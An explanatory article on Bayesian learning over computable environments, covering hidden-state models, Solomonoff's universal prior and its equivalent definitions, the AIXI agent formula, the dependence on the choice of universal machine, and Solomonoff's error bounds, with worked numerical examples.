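# Bayesian learning over computable environments with a Solomonoff prior, and the errors of approximating it

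## Environments, hidden states and Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning over computable environments is an idealised account of how an agent could learn about a world without knowing anything about it in advance. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives higher starting probabilities to those with shorter programs, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as experience comes in. Ray Solomonoff developed the version for pure prediction in papers published in 1964 and 1978. From 2000 onwards, Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. No computer can carry out either version exactly, so every working system is an approximation, and much of the theory is about how large the resulting errors are.

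The basic method is ordinary Bayesian inference in which the unknown quantity is an environment. It does not depend on computability or program length, and with two candidate environments a reader can work through it by hand.

### Histories, policies and environments

Time runs in steps. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's aim is to collect as much of it as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The history is the record of everything so far:

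h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given the history. An environment ν is the counterpart on the other side: a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability of a whole run of percepts. With e_{1:t} as shorthand for e_1 … e_t, and likewise for actions,

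ν(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t}) = ν(e_1 | a_1) × ν(e_2 | h_1 a_2) × … × ν(e_t | h_{t−1} a_t)

Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS* that the vertical bar is slightly misleading here. An environment assigns no probabilities to actions, which are inputs, like keystrokes to a program. The bar only separates inputs from outputs. Aslanides also requires that a percept never depend on the agent's future actions. The set-up keeps agent and environment strictly separate, which he admits is a simplification, since a real agent is part of the world it is learning about.

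The definition of an environment is otherwise very permissive. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error) assumes a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the complete state of its environment and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops that assumption. It gives the example of a shopper at the supermarket, who has to remember what is missing at home because the shelves there are not in view.

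### Hidden states

The kitchen shelves are a hidden state, a condition of the environment that affects percepts but is not observed. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) introduces the subject with another example, illness. A doctor sees the symptoms but not the illness, and may order another test before choosing a treatment.

The standard model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Besides its sets of states, actions and percepts it has three tables of probabilities:

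- T_0(s), the probability that the environment starts in state s;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that it moves from s to s′ when the agent takes action a;
- O(e | s), the probability that state s produces percept e.

A POMDP looks like a different kind of object from an environment as defined above, because its rules refer to states and not to histories. The difference disappears once one sums over the states. Any particular path through the hidden states has a definite probability of occurring and of producing the observed percepts, and the agent, not knowing which path occurred, adds up all of them:

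ν(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t}) = Σ T_0(s_0) × T(s_1 | s_0, a_1) O(e_1 | s_1) × … × T(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t) O(e_t | s_t)

where the sum runs over all sequences of states s_0, s_1, …, s_t. The left-hand side mentions only actions and percepts. A learner can therefore treat a POMDP as a rule about histories and forget that it ever had states.

Candidate A is an environment with no choice of action and percepts that are either 0 or 1. It has two hidden states, "high" and "low", and the first percept is equally likely to come from either. At each later step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9. The high state emits a 1 with probability 0.9, and the low state with probability 0.1. The probability of three 1s in a row is the sum of the contributions from the eight possible paths through the states. The path that stays high throughout contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2952, with three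 factors of 0.9 for the emissions and two for staying in the same state. The other seven paths together contribute 0.0090, so the total is 0.3042.

Listing paths soon becomes hopeless; twenty steps already give more than a million of them. The usual way round this is to carry along a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. Writing b_{t−1}(s) for the old belief, the new one is

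b_t(s′) = O(e_t | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_t) b_{t−1}(s) / Z_t

where Z_t is the same numerator added up over all s′. The inner sum moves the old belief forward by one step. The factor O then favours the states that would have made the new percept likely, and dividing by Z_t makes the probabilities add to one. Z_t is also useful in its own right, since it equals the probability of the new percept given everything before it. For candidate A and the percepts 1, 1, 1 the three values are 0.5, 0.756 and 0.8048, whose product is again 0.3042. The belief in the high state climbs from 0.5 to 0.9, then 0.976, then 0.985.

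Conversely, any rule about histories can be written as a POMDP by including enough of the history in the state, as Aslanides notes, though this may require infinitely many states. Describing environments with hidden states therefore loses no generality.

### The mixture and the posterior

So far the agent knew its environment and was ignorant only of the state. Suppose it does not know the environment either. It then needs an environment class, a countable set of candidates, and for each candidate ν a prior weight w_ν, a positive number that expresses how probable ν is before any data. The weights add up to one. The average of the candidates under these weights is the mixture, which by convention has the letter ξ:

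ξ(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t}) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t})

The mixture is itself an environment in the sense defined above, since it too gives probabilities of percepts from histories and actions. Its conditional probabilities are the agent's predictions. After a history h_t, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of ν into a posterior weight:

w_ν(h_t) = w_ν ν(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t}) / ξ(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t})

One can also update the weights one step at a time, multiplying each candidate ν's current weight by ν(e_t | h_{t−1} a_t) / ξ(e_t | h_{t−1} a_t). A candidate gains weight when it gave the latest percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept probability zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there regardless of later evidence.

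The agent's policy does not appear in these formulas because it contributes the same factor to the probability of the history under every candidate environment, and that factor cancels. The agent's actions are therefore not themselves evidence about which environment it is in, although they affect what evidence it sees.

We now add candidate B, a fair coin, with prior weights of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. The table shows how the learner's beliefs change as the 1s arrive.

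| Percepts so far | Probability under A | Probability under B | Posterior weight of A | Mixture's probability that the next percept is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| 1, 1 | 0.378 | 0.25 | 0.335 | 0.602 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.3042 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.639 |

Multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability it gives three 1s yields 0.25 × 0.3042 = 0.07605 for A and 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.09375 for the coin. These add up to 0.1698, so A's last posterior is 0.07605 / 0.1698, or about 0.448, and the coin is still slightly more likely. The first percept doesn't change the posterior, because both candidates gave it probability one half. It does change the prediction, because if A is true, the state is probably high after a 1.

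A prediction averages the candidates' probabilities using their posterior weights. After 1, 1, 1, candidate A gives the next 1 a probability of 0.811 and candidate B, the coin, gives it 0.5, so the correct average is 0.639. It is easy to use the prior weights by mistake, which would give 0.578 and ignore the evidence the three percepts give about whether A or B is the true environment.

### The true environment as one more hidden state

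The example tracks which environment is the true one and, if it is A, which state A is in. Both calculations used Bayes' rule, and they can be written as a single calculation in one large POMDP. Each state of this POMDP is a pair (ν, s), where ν is a candidate environment and s is one of its hidden states. The pair's starting probability is w_ν times the starting probability of s in ν. The second component moves according to ν's transition table, and the first never changes. Summing over the hidden states of the large POMDP means summing over candidates and, within each candidate, over paths, which is the formula for ξ.

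Learning the environment then means tracking a belief over pairs of environment and hidden state. The example has three such pairs, because the coin (B) needs only one state. After the observations 1, 1, 1, the belief is 0.441 for "A, high", 0.007 for "A, low" and 0.552 for "B". The posterior weight of A is the sum of the first two, 0.448.

Ross and colleagues use the same idea for an agent that knows which states exist but not the transition or observation probabilities. If the agent could see the states, it would learn these probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs. Because it cannot see them, it does not know the counts either, so the counts become part of the hidden state and the agent keeps a joint belief over states and counts. When it plans in this larger POMDP, it weighs learning about its environment against collecting reward in a single calculation and needs no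 separate rule for when to explore. After t steps the belief may have to cover as many as |S|^(t+1) combinations, where |S| is the number of original states, so practical versions track it only approximately.

Chance itself can also be treated as ignorance of a hidden state. Armstrong (2018) proved in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns m, there is an equivalent POMDP whose transitions and observations are all deterministic, so that only the initial state is uncertain. The proof uses tables that fix every random outcome in advance. Each table lists the next state for every state, action and turn, and the observation for every state and turn. The probability of a table is the product of the probabilities of its entries. The new POMDP draws one table at the start, stores it in the state with the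 original state and a turn counter, and then looks up each transition and observation in the table.

The two candidates of the example are simple in this form because there are no actions to choose. Over three turns, each needs eight initial states, one for every sequence of three percepts. Under the coin, all eight have probability 0.125. Under A, the sequences 1,1,1 and 0,0,0 have probability 0.3042 each, the four sequences with a single switch have 0.0738 each, and the two that alternate have 0.0482 each. Learning now works by eliminating initial states. The percepts 1, 1, 1 leave only one under each candidate, and comparing the probabilities of these two states gives the same posterior as before.

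Armstrong's notion of equivalence is stronger than the example needs. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, only once, and each button leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. In one environment the outcomes of the two buttons are independent, while in another a single hidden coin flip determines both. The agent can never tell these environments apart. Two agents who pressed different buttons under the same random draws could, because some pairs of outcomes never occur in the second environment. Armstrong calls environments counterfactually equivalent if even several agents comparing results in this way could not distinguish them, and his deterministic version of an environment is equivalent to the original in this sense.

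The theorem is more useful for understanding uncertainty than for computation. For the two-button environment with independent outcomes, the general construction yields 488,281,250 states, although eight are enough. The restriction to finitely many turns also matters, because the number of states in the construction grows with m. For a given sequence of actions, a deterministic POMDP with finitely many initial states can produce only finitely many different percept sequences, but the number of possible sequences of coin tosses grows without limit as the tossing continues.

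### Why the class is countable

A countable set is one whose members can be put in a list, possibly an endless one. The restriction comes from the demand that every candidate have a positive prior weight. At most ten candidates can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have any positive weight at all. In return the mixture has a simple property on which much of the theory rests. Every term in its sum is at least zero, so for every ν in the class

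ξ(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t}) ≥ w_ν ν(e_{1:t} | a_{1:t})

If the true environment is in the class, the mixture assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment assigns it, regardless of the history's length.

The set of all coins with a bias between 0 and 1 is uncountable, so it is too large for this approach. One can still do Bayesian inference by putting a probability density over the biases, as Ross and colleagues do with unknown transition probabilities, but then each exact bias has probability zero and the inequality gives no useful bound. Little may be lost by requiring a countable class. Leike cites a 2009 result by Daniil Ryabko that if an uncountable class has good predictors at all, a mixture over some countable part of it also predicts well in the long run. The class of all computable environments is countable anyway, because every program is a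 finite string of symbols.

The more serious assumption is that the true environment is in the class. Leike considers this "rather weak" for a class as large as all computable environments, but it would be very strong for a class containing only A and B.

### Two measures of error

To say how good the mixture's predictions are, one compares them with those of the true environment, written μ. A common penalty for a probabilistic forecast is the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. Over the first n steps it is

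D_n(μ‖ξ) = E_μ[ ln( μ(e_{1:n} | a_{1:n}) / ξ(e_{1:n} | a_{1:n}) ) ]

where E_μ is the average over the histories that μ produces together with the agent's policy. It is zero if the two distributions agree and otherwise positive. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping μ and ξ generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base two it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

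Cumulative squared error looks at the probabilities themselves. At each step, take the difference between the true and the predicted probability of every possible next percept, square the differences and add them up. Then add up the steps and take the expectation:

S_n = E_μ[ Σ_{t=1}^{n} Σ_e ( μ(e | h_{t−1} a_t) − ξ(e | h_{t−1} a_t) )² ]

S_n is cumulative because we want to know whether the errors die out. If a predictor stayed wrong by a fixed amount at every step, S_n would grow forever. So if S_n stays below some bound for all n, the squared errors must on average shrink towards zero.

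Pinsker's inequality, which Leike quotes, implies that the squared error at any single step is at most that step's KL divergence in nats. The single-step divergences, averaged over histories, add up to D_n, so S_n ≤ D_n. In the two-candidate example, if A is the true environment, the KL divergence of the mixture from A over the first three percepts is about 0.155 nats, and the cumulative squared error is about 0.140.

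## The Solomonoff prior over all computable environments

The prior weights of 1/4 and 3/4 in the two-candidate example were arbitrary. A class with infinitely many environments needs a rule for assigning weights. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to more than one. Solomonoff's rule gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition starts with a kind of computer.

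### Machines and program length

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on unlimited tapes. The theory uses a variant called the monotone Turing machine. As Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe it in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, this machine reads its program, a string of bits, from an input tape, does its working on a second tape, and writes its output on a third. The input and output tapes move in one direction only, so further input can lengthen the output but not change what is already written. The machine does not have to stop, which suits a model of an environment that keeps sending percepts.

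Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate all the others. List the monotone machines as T_1, T_2, … and give each a binary code word I(i), in such a way that no code word is the beginning of another. A universal machine U reads a code word and then treats the rest of the input as the corresponding machine would:

U(I(i) p) = T_i(p)

The condition on code words makes them self-delimiting, meaning that U can detect where each one ends without a special marker. It also limits how many can be short, because by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−length) over all code words is at most one.

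The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. (For this definition the machine halts after printing x, and its programs are themselves self-delimiting.) Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the example of a string of one million ones, which has a very short description. A typical random string of the same length has none much shorter than itself. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the complexity of its number in a list of all environments. No algorithm computes K for every string, and practical work substitutes estimates from compression programs.

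### Feeding the machine random bits

Solomonoff's own definition starts with a universal machine whose input comes from tosses of a fair coin. The prior probability M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ_{p : U(p) = x*} 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here x* stands for any output that begins with x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the formula adds these probabilities for all minimal programs whose output begins with x. A minimal program ends with the last bit that U has read when it writes the last bit of x. Including only minimal programs avoids double counting.

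A toy machine with only three code words shows how the sum works, although it is far from universal:

- 0 means "copy the rest of the input to the output";
- 10 means "print 1s forever";
- 11 means "print a single 1 and then nothing more".

The output begins with 11 if the input starts with 011, which has probability 1/8, or with 10, which has probability 1/4, so M(11) = 3/8. Only the input 010 gives an output beginning with 10, so M(10) = 1/8. All three code words can produce a first 1, and each has probability 1/4, so M(1) = 3/4.

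The copy instruction also shows how a deterministic machine can represent chance. It copies the remaining coin tosses to the output, which is therefore a series of fair coin tosses. A more elaborate program can process the tosses first to produce any other computable kind of randomness.

On a universal machine, the shortest programs for x dominate the sum, so Hutter writes M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)). Here −log₂ M(x) and K(x) differ by at most a term that grows like the logarithm of the length of x.

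### Why the probabilities can fall short of one

In the toy example M(10) and M(11) add up to 1/2, but M(1) is 3/4. The missing 1/4 belongs to the third code word, whose output ends after the first 1. M is therefore a semimeasure, which satisfies

M(ε) ≤ 1 and M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1)

where ε is the empty string. A probability measure satisfies both with equality.

No general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print again, so we can't simply exclude the programs that fall silent. For the same reason, no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. A program can, however, list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program produces, for each x, a rising series of estimates that converges to the right value, though it need not give any bound on their error. M is lower semicomputable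 because we can estimate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) each time another minimal program p turns out to print x. Wood and colleagues state that, ignoring the value at the empty string, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the output distributions of monotone machines with coin tosses as input.

The shortfall carries over to predictions. After a first 1, the toy prior gives the next 1 a probability of M(11)/M(1) = 1/2 and the next 0 a probability of 1/6, which leaves 1/3 for silence. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the prior at every step so that nothing is left over. It sets M_norm(ε) = 1 and, for each next bit b,

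M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) × M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

The two probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that the normalised prior predicts just as well as M because normalisation never lowers the probability of a string.

Another repair is the measure mixture, which Leike and Hutter (2015) describe alongside normalisation in *On the Computability of AIXI*. It excludes from the start every program that will eventually stop printing. The two repairs can give different probabilities. In the toy example, normalisation gives a first 1 the probability 3/4 because it still counts the third code word at that point. The measure mixture has already excluded that code word and, after rescaling, gives 2/3. The measure mixture is also further from being computable than normalisation, since it depends on which programs will keep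 printing forever.

### The prior as a mixture

The second definition goes back to Leonid Levin and uses the mixture ξ from the previous section. The environment class is now the set of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the prior weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)):

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

The inequality ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) holds even if the weights add up to less than one. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the same inequality for M.

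The two definitions agree for the toy machine. Its code words stand for three environments: a fair coin with weight 1/2, an endless run of 1s with weight 1/4, and a single 1 followed by no further output, also with weight 1/4. Under the mixture, the string 11 has probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/8, as before.

Wood and colleagues proved that this works in general. Every program for a universal machine consists of a code word and a remainder. Grouping the programs by code word turns the sum over programs into

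M(x) = Σ_i 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) ν_i(x)

where ν_i is the output distribution of machine T_i. So every Solomonoff prior is a mixture. For the converse they start from a mixture and build a machine. They break each weight into powers of 1/2 and assign a code word of the right length to each piece. An environment with weight 3/8, for example, gets one code word of two bits and another of three. The two constructions therefore define exactly the same set of priors. Before this proof, it was known only that any prior of one sort is at most a constant multiple of any prior of the other.

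The theorem requires the weights to be positive, lower semicomputable and no more than one in total, and the code words to be self-delimiting. It does not cover the empty string, where M equals one and ξ is always smaller. Because the theorem equates two sets of priors, it does not imply that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) on one fixed machine reproduce that machine's M exactly. The mixture with those weights agrees with M only up to a constant factor.

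Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, found a gap in the second half of the proof. Different machines can have the same output distribution, so a list of machines that covers every environment may still omit some machines, and the machine built from the list might then not be universal. He repairs the proof by using a machine already known to be universal as the list's entry for an environment it generates. The machine built from the list can then simulate any missing machine by running the universal one.

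Sterkenburg also shows that different weights can give the same prior. The class contains mixtures of its own members, so one can move weight from single environments to a mixture of them without changing any prediction. In the toy example, one can move 1/8 from the coin and 1/8 from the endless 1s to an environment that behaves like each of them with probability one half, and every string keeps its probability. Sterkenburg uses such transfers to write any Solomonoff prior with computable weights that total exactly one, or with weights that are all at least a constant multiple of 2^(−K(ν)). Hutter had argued that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are optimal among all choices. Sterkenburg calls this optimality meaningless, because every universal mixture has a representation with weights of that kind.

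### Which definitions coincide

Some authors define a universal prior by the inequality alone, as any lower semicomputable prior that gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any lower semicomputable semimeasure gives it. Wood and colleagues show that this definition includes every Solomonoff prior and some other priors too. For any program whose output begins with a string x of n bits, another program runs the first until it has output n bits and then stops. The extra instructions take about K(n) bits, so in any Solomonoff prior at least a fraction c × 2^(−K(n)) of M(x) goes to outputs that end at x, for some constant c > 0. Now take a prior that satisfies the inequality and change its first step so that 0 and 1 each have probability exactly 1/2. The inequality still holds with smaller constants, but no probability is left for the empty output, so the result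 cannot be a Solomonoff prior. The difference matters little for learning, because the convergence proofs need only the inequality.

The most recent account, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026), distinguishes three meanings of "universal machine". The strictest requires the machine to be able to imitate every machine, as above. A weaker one requires only that the machine's output distribution satisfy the inequality. The weakest requires only that the machine be able to print any string. A machine that copies its input meets the weakest condition but not the inequality, because it gives a run of n zeros probability 2^(−n), while a machine that prints only zeros gives it probability one.

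Young also proves a more general equivalence. For any list of lower semicomputable semimeasures that includes all the universal mixtures, the mixtures that give every entry a positive lower semicomputable weight are exactly the Solomonoff priors. In particular, a mixture of Solomonoff priors for different machines is also the Solomonoff prior of some machine.

Sterkenburg proved that the set of priors stays the same if the input bits come from any computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, such as a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, instead of from a fair coin. The result holds for universal machines whose code words all have positive probability under that distribution.

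| Definition | Same set as the Solomonoff priors? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | Wood and colleagues, with Sterkenburg's repair |
| Mixture of such mixtures | Yes | Young |
| Universal machine with suitably biased random input | Yes | Sterkenburg |
| Any lower semicomputable semimeasure that satisfies the inequality | No, the set is larger | Wood and colleagues |

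Normalised priors do not belong to the set either, since they have no missing probability at any step.

### Environments that react to actions

The machine described so far prints a sequence that nobody can influence. For an agent that acts, the machine needs the actions as a second input. Leike and Hutter therefore model an environment as a chronological conditional semimeasure. It is conditional because it takes a sequence of actions and returns a semimeasure over percepts, and chronological because it meets the earlier condition that percepts never depend on future actions. The class contains all lower semicomputable environments of this kind. The mixture averages them as before, with prior weights w_ν equal to 2^(−K(ν)) up to a constant factor.

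Every finite POMDP belongs to this class if a program can compute the entries of its tables to any desired accuracy. The probability of a percept sequence is then a sum over finitely many hidden paths, and each term is computable, so the probability is computable too. Each row of the tables sums to one, so no probability is lost, and the POMDP defines a computable measure.

The prior weight of a POMDP depends on the length of the shortest description of its tables. A POMDP with 10 hidden states, 4 actions and 5 percepts has 9 free numbers for the starting state, 360 for the transitions and 40 for the observations. At 8 bits each, the tables take 3,272 bits, so the weight is at least about 2^(−3272), apart from a constant factor for the program that does the summing. Regular tables take far fewer bits. For example, Candidate A of the previous section contains only the probabilities 0.5, 0.9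 and 0.1 and needs only a short program.

Leike and Hutter note that the class is more general than POMDPs. A short program can give a reward at step t exactly when t is prime, but a POMDP with finitely many states cannot, because any percept sequence it produces with certainty eventually becomes periodic. However, a POMDP with a transition probability that no program can compute generally lies outside the class, although the class contains POMDPs with probabilities arbitrarily close to its own.

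### The AIXI formula

AIXI chooses the action that maximises expected reward under this mixture. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. With t for the present step and m for the last step that counts, it is

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_t + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum runs over all programs q that output exactly the percepts e_1 … e_m when they receive the actions a_1 … a_m. The percepts before step t have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that gets one of them wrong. This is Bayes' rule for deterministic candidates, since the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The formula doesn't divide by the probability of the history because that probability is the same for every action and so cannot change which action is best. Random environments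 enter as mixtures of deterministic programs, much as in Armstrong's tables of fixed outcomes.

**The rewards.** The square bracket is the total reward from now until step m along one possible future.

Each Σ_e sums over the possible percepts at one step. Together with the program weights, these sums give the expected total reward, up to the constant factor just mentioned.

The **maxima over actions** express the agent's assumption that it will choose the best action at each future step, given what it has seen by then. Maxima and sums therefore alternate in chronological order.

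A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose only two programs fit the history. The left button gives a reward of 0.45 under both. The right button gives 1 every time under a two-bit program and 0 every time under a one-bit program. The programs have weights of 1/4 and 1/2, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With one step to go, the left button is better, since the right one has an expected reward of only 0.33. With two steps to go, pressing left twice yields 0.90. Pressing right first has an expected total of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.45 ≈ 0.97, because the agent can press right again if it got a reward and switch to left if it didn't. If the agent had to fix both presses in advance, it could expect at most 0.90. Like the planner of Ross and colleagues, AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out.

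The example also shows that the choice of horizon m changes behaviour. Leike and Hutter replace the fixed horizon with a discount function, which multiplies the reward at step t by a number γ_t, where the γ_t have a finite sum. Setting γ_t to one up to step m and to zero afterwards recovers Hutter's version. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that no trade-off between near and distant rewards is uniquely correct for tasks without a fixed end, so the designer has to choose one. Ties between actions are another reason the formula does not always determine a single agent.

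Missing probability also affects what the formula means. A program that stops producing output before step m contributes nothing, not even the rewards it produced before stopping. Leike and Hutter observe that using this definition with an infinite horizon means assuming that the agent survives forever. They prefer a recursive definition that adds up rewards one step at a time.

### The choice of universal machine

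K, M and AIXI all depend on the machine U, and the definitions don't say which one to use. The invariance theorem limits the effect. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run any program for V if the program comes after a fixed interpreter, whose length we call c bits. So for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The same holds with the machines exchanged and another constant c′. Neither constant depends on x. For environments this means

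2^(−K_U(ν)) ≥ 2^(−c) × 2^(−K_V(ν))

Changing the machine can therefore divide an environment's weight by as much as 2^c. This factor is 1,024 if the translation takes ten bits, and about 10^30 if it takes a hundred. The odds between two environments can change by a larger factor, up to 2^(c+c′), if one loses weight while the other gains.

Enough data can outweigh the choice of machine. If the candidates are an endless run of 1s and a fair coin, each 1 that arrives doubles the odds in favour of the run. A run that starts with 2^-100 times the coin's weight is therefore level with it after a hundred 1s. After only twenty percepts, though, the choice of machine may still determine which candidate is favoured. A universal machine can also be built to favour any chosen environment. Giving that environment the code word 0 and putting a 1 in front of all the other code words keeps the machine universal,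 but gives the environment a weight of at least 1/2.

Critics say this makes the prior subjective. Leike argues that unlucky or adversarial priors can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that measures of intelligence and optimality that depend on the prior are "entirely subjective". Young also acknowledges that a bad enough machine makes the guaranteed error bounds arbitrarily large.

Hutter replies that K is nearly independent of the machine, since changing the machine alters K only by an additive constant. He still counts the dependence among the two most important criticisms of the field, and regards the search for "natural" universal machines as the field's most important open problem and probably its hardest. He suggests listing the properties a good machine should have and proving that some machine has them all or, more ambitiously, looking for a single best machine. His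 reply is convincing for long histories, where a constant number of bits hardly matters, but the objection still holds for short ones until someone solves the open problem.

Averaging over all universal machines moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the weights of a second prior over machines. Young recognises this about his hierarchical Solomonoff induction, in which the learner updates the second prior on a set of separate training sequences. He proves that the average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some other machine.

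Solomonoff justified his prior partly by indifference, since fair tosses make all inputs of the same length equally likely, and partly by Occam's razor, which holds that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Sterkenburg replies that both arguments depend on the coin being fair, which is not essential. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, an input of ten 1s has probability 0.35 and the single bit 0 has probability 0.1, so a longer input can be more likely than a shorter one. A weaker form of Occam's razor survives this objection. No lower semicomputable weights can exceed 2^(−K(ν)) by more than a constant factor, so any of these priors must give very complex environments very little weight, although what counts as complex still depends on the machine.

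Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, repeat that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, but allow that it may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. They add that a designer could use the choice of machine to favour environments that resemble the actual world without excluding any others.

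## Guarantees for the exact learner, and their limits

The choice of universal machine changes prior weights by constant factors. Solomonoff's theorem implies that each factor can add only a fixed amount of total error for a learner that only predicts. An agent that acts has no comparable guarantee, because its prior also influences which evidence it ever sees.

### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff first proposed his method in 1964 and published the theorem in 1978 (*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*). The theorem bounds the cumulative squared error S_n of the mixture ξ, provided that the true environment μ is in the class. Solomonoff proved it for binary sequences. In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, Hutter extended it to any finite set of percepts and any countable class.

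The proof starts from dominance, the inequality that holds between the mixture and every member of the class:

ξ(e_{1:n} | a_{1:n}) ≥ w_μ μ(e_{1:n} | a_{1:n})

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln( μ(e_{1:n} | a_{1:n}) / ξ(e_{1:n} | a_{1:n}) ) ≤ ln(1/w_μ)

This holds for every history, so it also holds for the average over histories, which is the KL divergence D_n. Hence D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ) for any number of steps n.

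The relation S_n ≤ D_n does the rest. It rests on the claim that the squared error at each step is at most that step's KL divergence, which still needs a proof. Suppose first that there are only two possible percepts, and that the true probability of a 1 is y while the mixture predicts z. The squared errors for the two percepts add up to 2(y − z)², so the claim is

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

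Both sides are zero when z = y. The derivative of the right side minus the left with respect to z is (z − y)(1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the difference grows as z moves away from y in either direction.

With more than two percepts, Hutter sorts them into two groups, those to which the mixture gives at least their true probability and the rest. Treating each group as a single percept never increases the KL divergence. Within a group, the differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones all have the same sign, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum. The general case therefore follows from the two-percept case.

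Putting the pieces together gives, for every n,

S_n ≤ D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ)

With the weight w_μ = 2^(−K(μ)), the right-hand side is K(μ) ln 2. The missing probability in the Solomonoff prior does not invalidate the bound, because normalisation preserves dominance.

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total expected squared error over all time is at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69. The worst possible prediction gives probability one to one percept when a different percept is certain. Its squared error is 2, so the bound allows at most 34 such predictions. Candidate A in the earlier example has a prior weight of 1/4, so its limit is ln 4, or about 1.39. The first three percepts account for 0.155 of that.

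Changing the machine fits easily into this picture. If the new machine needs c extra bits to describe μ, the bound rises by 0.693c.

### What a finite total implies

Since the squared errors have a finite expected sum over infinitely many steps, they converge to zero with probability one. Hutter also notes in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that if the expected total is at most c, the expected number of steps with a deviation above ε is at most c/ε². For the environment of 100 bits, the predicted probability of a given percept is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 6,931 steps on average. With only two possible percepts, this bound is halved because S_n counts every deviation twice.

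Someone who has to guess the next percept may care more about the number of wrong guesses. Let E_μ be the expected number of errors in n steps for a predictor that knows μ and always guesses the likeliest percept, and E_ξ the number for a predictor that does the same with ξ. Hutter proves that

E_ξ − E_μ ≤ D_n + √(4 E_μ D_n + D_n²)

In a deterministic environment the informed predictor makes no errors, so the mixture makes at most 2D_n, which is 139 for an environment of 100 bits. With the same D_n, if the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors in the first 10,000 steps, the mixture makes at most about 600 more. If it makes 100,000 in the first million, the mixture makes at most about 5,300 more, so the bound on the excess falls from 60 per cent of the informed predictor's errors to about 5 per cent. Leike adds that the square-root term is necessary only for environments whose probabilities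 come close to one half.

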